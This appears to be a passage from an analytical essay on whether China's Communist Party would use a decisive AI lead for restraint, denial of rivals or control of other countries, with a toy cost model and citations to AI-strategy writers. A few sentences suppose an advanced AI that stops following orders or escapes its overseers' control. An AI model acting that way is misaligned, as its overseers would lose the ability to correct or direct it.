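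*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, calls Amodei's argument strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI. The criticism is fair, since Myanmar's generals have repressed their own people for decades without trying to rule their neighbours.

Other critics doubt that there is a race to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the US-China race for dominance largely a fiction, promoted mainly in the West and often by people who profit from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which fits its small orders for American chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever first builds AI as capable as people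 will win everything.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, other countries could resist together and eventually catch up. Even Anthropic warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. These are reasons to think AI is less likely to give any country a decisive advantage, but they don't settle what the Party would do with one.

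### The commitment problem

A Party that wanted only to survive might still use decisive AI to control other countries, because those countries could not reliably promise to leave it alone. If China had decisive AI, Washington might promise never to threaten Party rule. But if American engineers caught up ten years later, a new president could break that promise. Beijing would foresee this, so it would have a reason to act while it still could. Scholars call this a commitment problem, in which a state may make a promise sincerely but be unable to guarantee that it will keep it when circumstances change.

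Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the reverse case, in which the United States gets powerful AI first and other governments fear it. They identify two difficulties. In a "power shift", a state becomes so strong that the penalties restraining it today no longer matter. In a "type shift", its aims change because new leaders take over or the existing ones acquire new ambitions. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can work when one of them believes its survival is at stake.

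Beijing could easily find signs of a threat. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes a strategy that Amodei published in 2024. Democracies would first use a lead in AI to keep autocracies from attacking them. AI could then defeat censorship and improve education until the Chinese people achieved democratic reforms themselves. In 2026, Amodei added that democratic intelligence services should use AI to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside.

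Amodei does not speak for the American government, but the Party may not distinguish much between the two. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Leaders who already suspect an American plot to overthrow them could easily take Amodei's essays as confirmation.

Imperfect promises can still help. Patell and Guest point out that a government may be unsure whether decisive AI is possible, whether its rival will get it or whether the rival would use it, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent a war. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very hard for a state to crush its rivals even if it later wanted to. A China with decisive AI could demand these guarantees from Washington, for example limits on American computing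 power.

### Restraint, denial and control

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the choice between restraint and control depends on the cost of controlling other countries. V is the value that China's leaders place on staying in power, and G is the value they place on dominance itself, which is zero for a pure security-seeker. If they show restraint, a rival later catches up and ends their rule with probability q. Control costs c and, for simplicity, removes this danger completely.

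A security-seeker prefers control to restraint if:

qV > c

A hegemony-seeker prefers control if:

qV + G > c

Let V be 100, q be 0.1 and G be 40. The expected loss from restraint is then 0.1 × 100 = 10. If controlling other countries brings a loss of 30, the security-seeker leaves them alone, while the hegemony-seeker acts because 10 + 40 is more than 30. If control brings a loss of only 5, both act. Decisive AI would reduce the loss from control, so it could lead a frightened government and an ambitious one to behave in the same way.

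The leaders would also have a third option, which is to stop rivals from building comparable AI and otherwise leave them alone. Suppose this denial costs 3 and cuts q to 0.01. Its total cost is:

3 + 0.01 × 100 = 4

The table gives the net cost of each option. Lower is better, and a negative number is a gain.

| Option | Security-seeker, c = 30 | Security-seeker, c = 5 | Hegemony-seeker, c = 30 | Hegemony-seeker, c = 5 |
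|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Denial | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Control | 30 | 5 | −10 | −35 |

Leaders seeking regime security would choose denial in both cases, and leaders seeking global hegemony would choose control. Leaders seeking regional primacy would value dominance only in East Asia, so they would probably choose control there and denial elsewhere.

Denial would come close to global hegemony, because China would be enforcing one of the most important rules in the world on countries that had not accepted it. Beijing might sabotage foreign data centres, restrict the supply of chips or send inspectors into American laboratories, and it would have to continue for as long as anyone could catch up. Other countries could still hold elections and run their own economies, but they could not defend themselves if Beijing later wanted more.

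The security-seeker would choose restraint only if the danger from rivals was already small. If q were 0.03, for instance, the loss would be 3 under restraint and still 4 under denial. Credible American assurances could therefore change the Party's choice if its leaders mainly wanted to survive. They would not stop the hegemony-seeker, who would gain from control even if q were zero.

### Nuclear weapons

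Seeking control would be much more dangerous if other countries could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove this danger by locating the quietest submarines, sabotaging nuclear forces with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Amodei is less certain but thinks relying on nuclear deterrence is too risky. He suggests that AI propaganda and surveillance might let one country take over another without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

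Patell and Guest are more sceptical, because an attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. To see how hard this might be, imagine that a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and China has a 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Even if China had a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived, and a single submarine could destroy many Chinese cities. This calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. But a new sensor might expose every submarine at once, or a flaw in the sensor might leave them all hidden, and Beijing could not fully test it before a war.

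Even a small risk of this kind could deter a security-seeker from attempting control. A 10% chance of a war that ended Party rule would add 10 to the expected loss from an attempt. At c = 5, the security-seeker would then lose 15 by attempting control, compared with 4 by choosing denial. The hegemony-seeker would still gain 25 from control, and would switch to denial only if the chance of such a war rose above 39%. But denial could also start a war, particularly if it involved attacks on American data centres. If denial carried more than a 6% chance of a war that ended Party rule, restraint would be the security-seeker's best choice.

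The danger of war might be greatest before China had AI that gave it a decisive advantage. A rival that expected to lose its ability to resist could attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise restraint, though researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. A Party that put survival first would have a strong reason to reassure other governments before it gained that advantage, or to hide its progress from them.

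### Overextension and control of the AI

Empires have often struggled because they needed too many soldiers and officials. Nearly five times as many people live outside China as inside it, and the Party could not police them all as closely as it polices its own citizens. Some Chinese scholars already worry that Beijing is taking on too much abroad.

AI could weaken this limit. Amodei argues that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. Using drones and AI surveillance would reduce that dependence. Beijing could also achieve hegemony without policing every foreigner, by threatening governments and leaving them to enforce its rules. The risk of overextension is therefore a better reason to expect indirect control than no control.

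The Party would also have to trust its own AI. A system strong enough to defeat other armies could threaten China's leaders if it stopped following orders or if a rival faction seized it. Aschenbrenner expects that a robot army obeying a single leader would end the danger of coups. This might appeal to Xi, but his colleagues would lose any remaining protection against him. Xi would also depend on the engineers and officers who ran the system, and he has purged many of the generals he once trusted.

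A Party that cares most about survival might therefore decide not to build such AI. Aschenbrenner says the Party might stifle the technology with regulation, though he would not count on that. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that both the United States and China should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence if there is a real chance that it would start a war, escape control or upset a country's politics.

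China and the United States may each expect the other to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the outcomes as supporters of racing see them, with higher scores being better. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these scores because they think racing brings much larger dangers, including losing control of the AI. The Party's usual concern with control gives it good reason to agree, but only if it also believes Washington can be persuaded to stop.

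### Foreign critics and growing aims

Denial would protect the Party from rival AI but not from foreign ideas. If free societies threaten it merely by existing, as some analysts believe, it would still have to worry about a successful democracy in Taiwan and Chinese dissidents in Canada. If these threats left q at 0.03 after denial instead of 0.01, denial would cost 6 in total, and a security-seeker who could control other countries for 5 would do so. Beijing might instead demand only that foreign governments silence its critics. People abroad would lose significant freedom, but this would fall well short of Beijing governing them.

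Advanced AI would also make critics less dangerous to the Party. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove nearly every threat that has brought down dictators, with robots policing the population and software judging each citizen's loyalty. A government with such tools would have little to fear from a foreign newspaper. Rival AI would then be the main foreign danger, so leaders who want only to stay in power would be more likely to pursue denial than full control, though they might misjudge the danger.

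Their aims might also grow once they had more power. Patell and Guest warn that this could make a sincere promise worthless, and Aschenbrenner thinks almost anyone would be tempted to use superintelligence to crush opposition. In the model, a small temptation is enough to make leaders choose control. If control costs 5 and denial costs 4, leaders who come to value dominance at only 2 see the net cost of control fall to 3.

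The best evidence against this worry is that China's territorial claims have grown very little since the early 1950s, although the country has become far stronger. But other countries could always make expansion dangerous for China during those years, and a decisive lead in AI would remove that restraint. Xi is in his seventies, so a lasting advantage would pass to successors whose aims nobody knows.

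Mattis and Reisboard, who see no clear limit to the Party's objectives, would expect it to value dominance highly from the beginning. If they are right, a Party with decisive AI would find control attractive almost regardless of the sacrifices still required. If the Party mainly wants security, denial is more likely, though a small change in its fears or ambitions could lead it to seek control instead.

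### Any country with a decisive lead

The model would also apply to the United States. An American government with decisive AI would have to wonder whether China would catch up and what it would do then. Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use a lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear weapons. Both propose a form of denial. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan for allied democracies to race ahead would damage American security.

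The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a partly reassuring precedent, because the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, so an attack would have been very dangerous. A decisive lead in AI might leave a rival with no comparable defence.

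American leaders also differ from the Party's leaders in ways that matter for the model. Chinese leaders have more to lose from a rival's success because they might expect prison or worse if they lost power, whereas an American president would return to private life. Courts, Congress and voters can also obstruct a president who wants to dominate other countries. Amodei warns that such safeguards are weakening in some democracies and that AI could help leaders get around them because it takes so few people to operate.

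Regular elections also make American promises harder for Beijing to trust, since the next president may have different aims. A Party concerned only with its survival would therefore have reason to stop the United States, if it could, from getting AI that would give it a decisive advantage, just as Washington now tries to stop China from getting the best chips.
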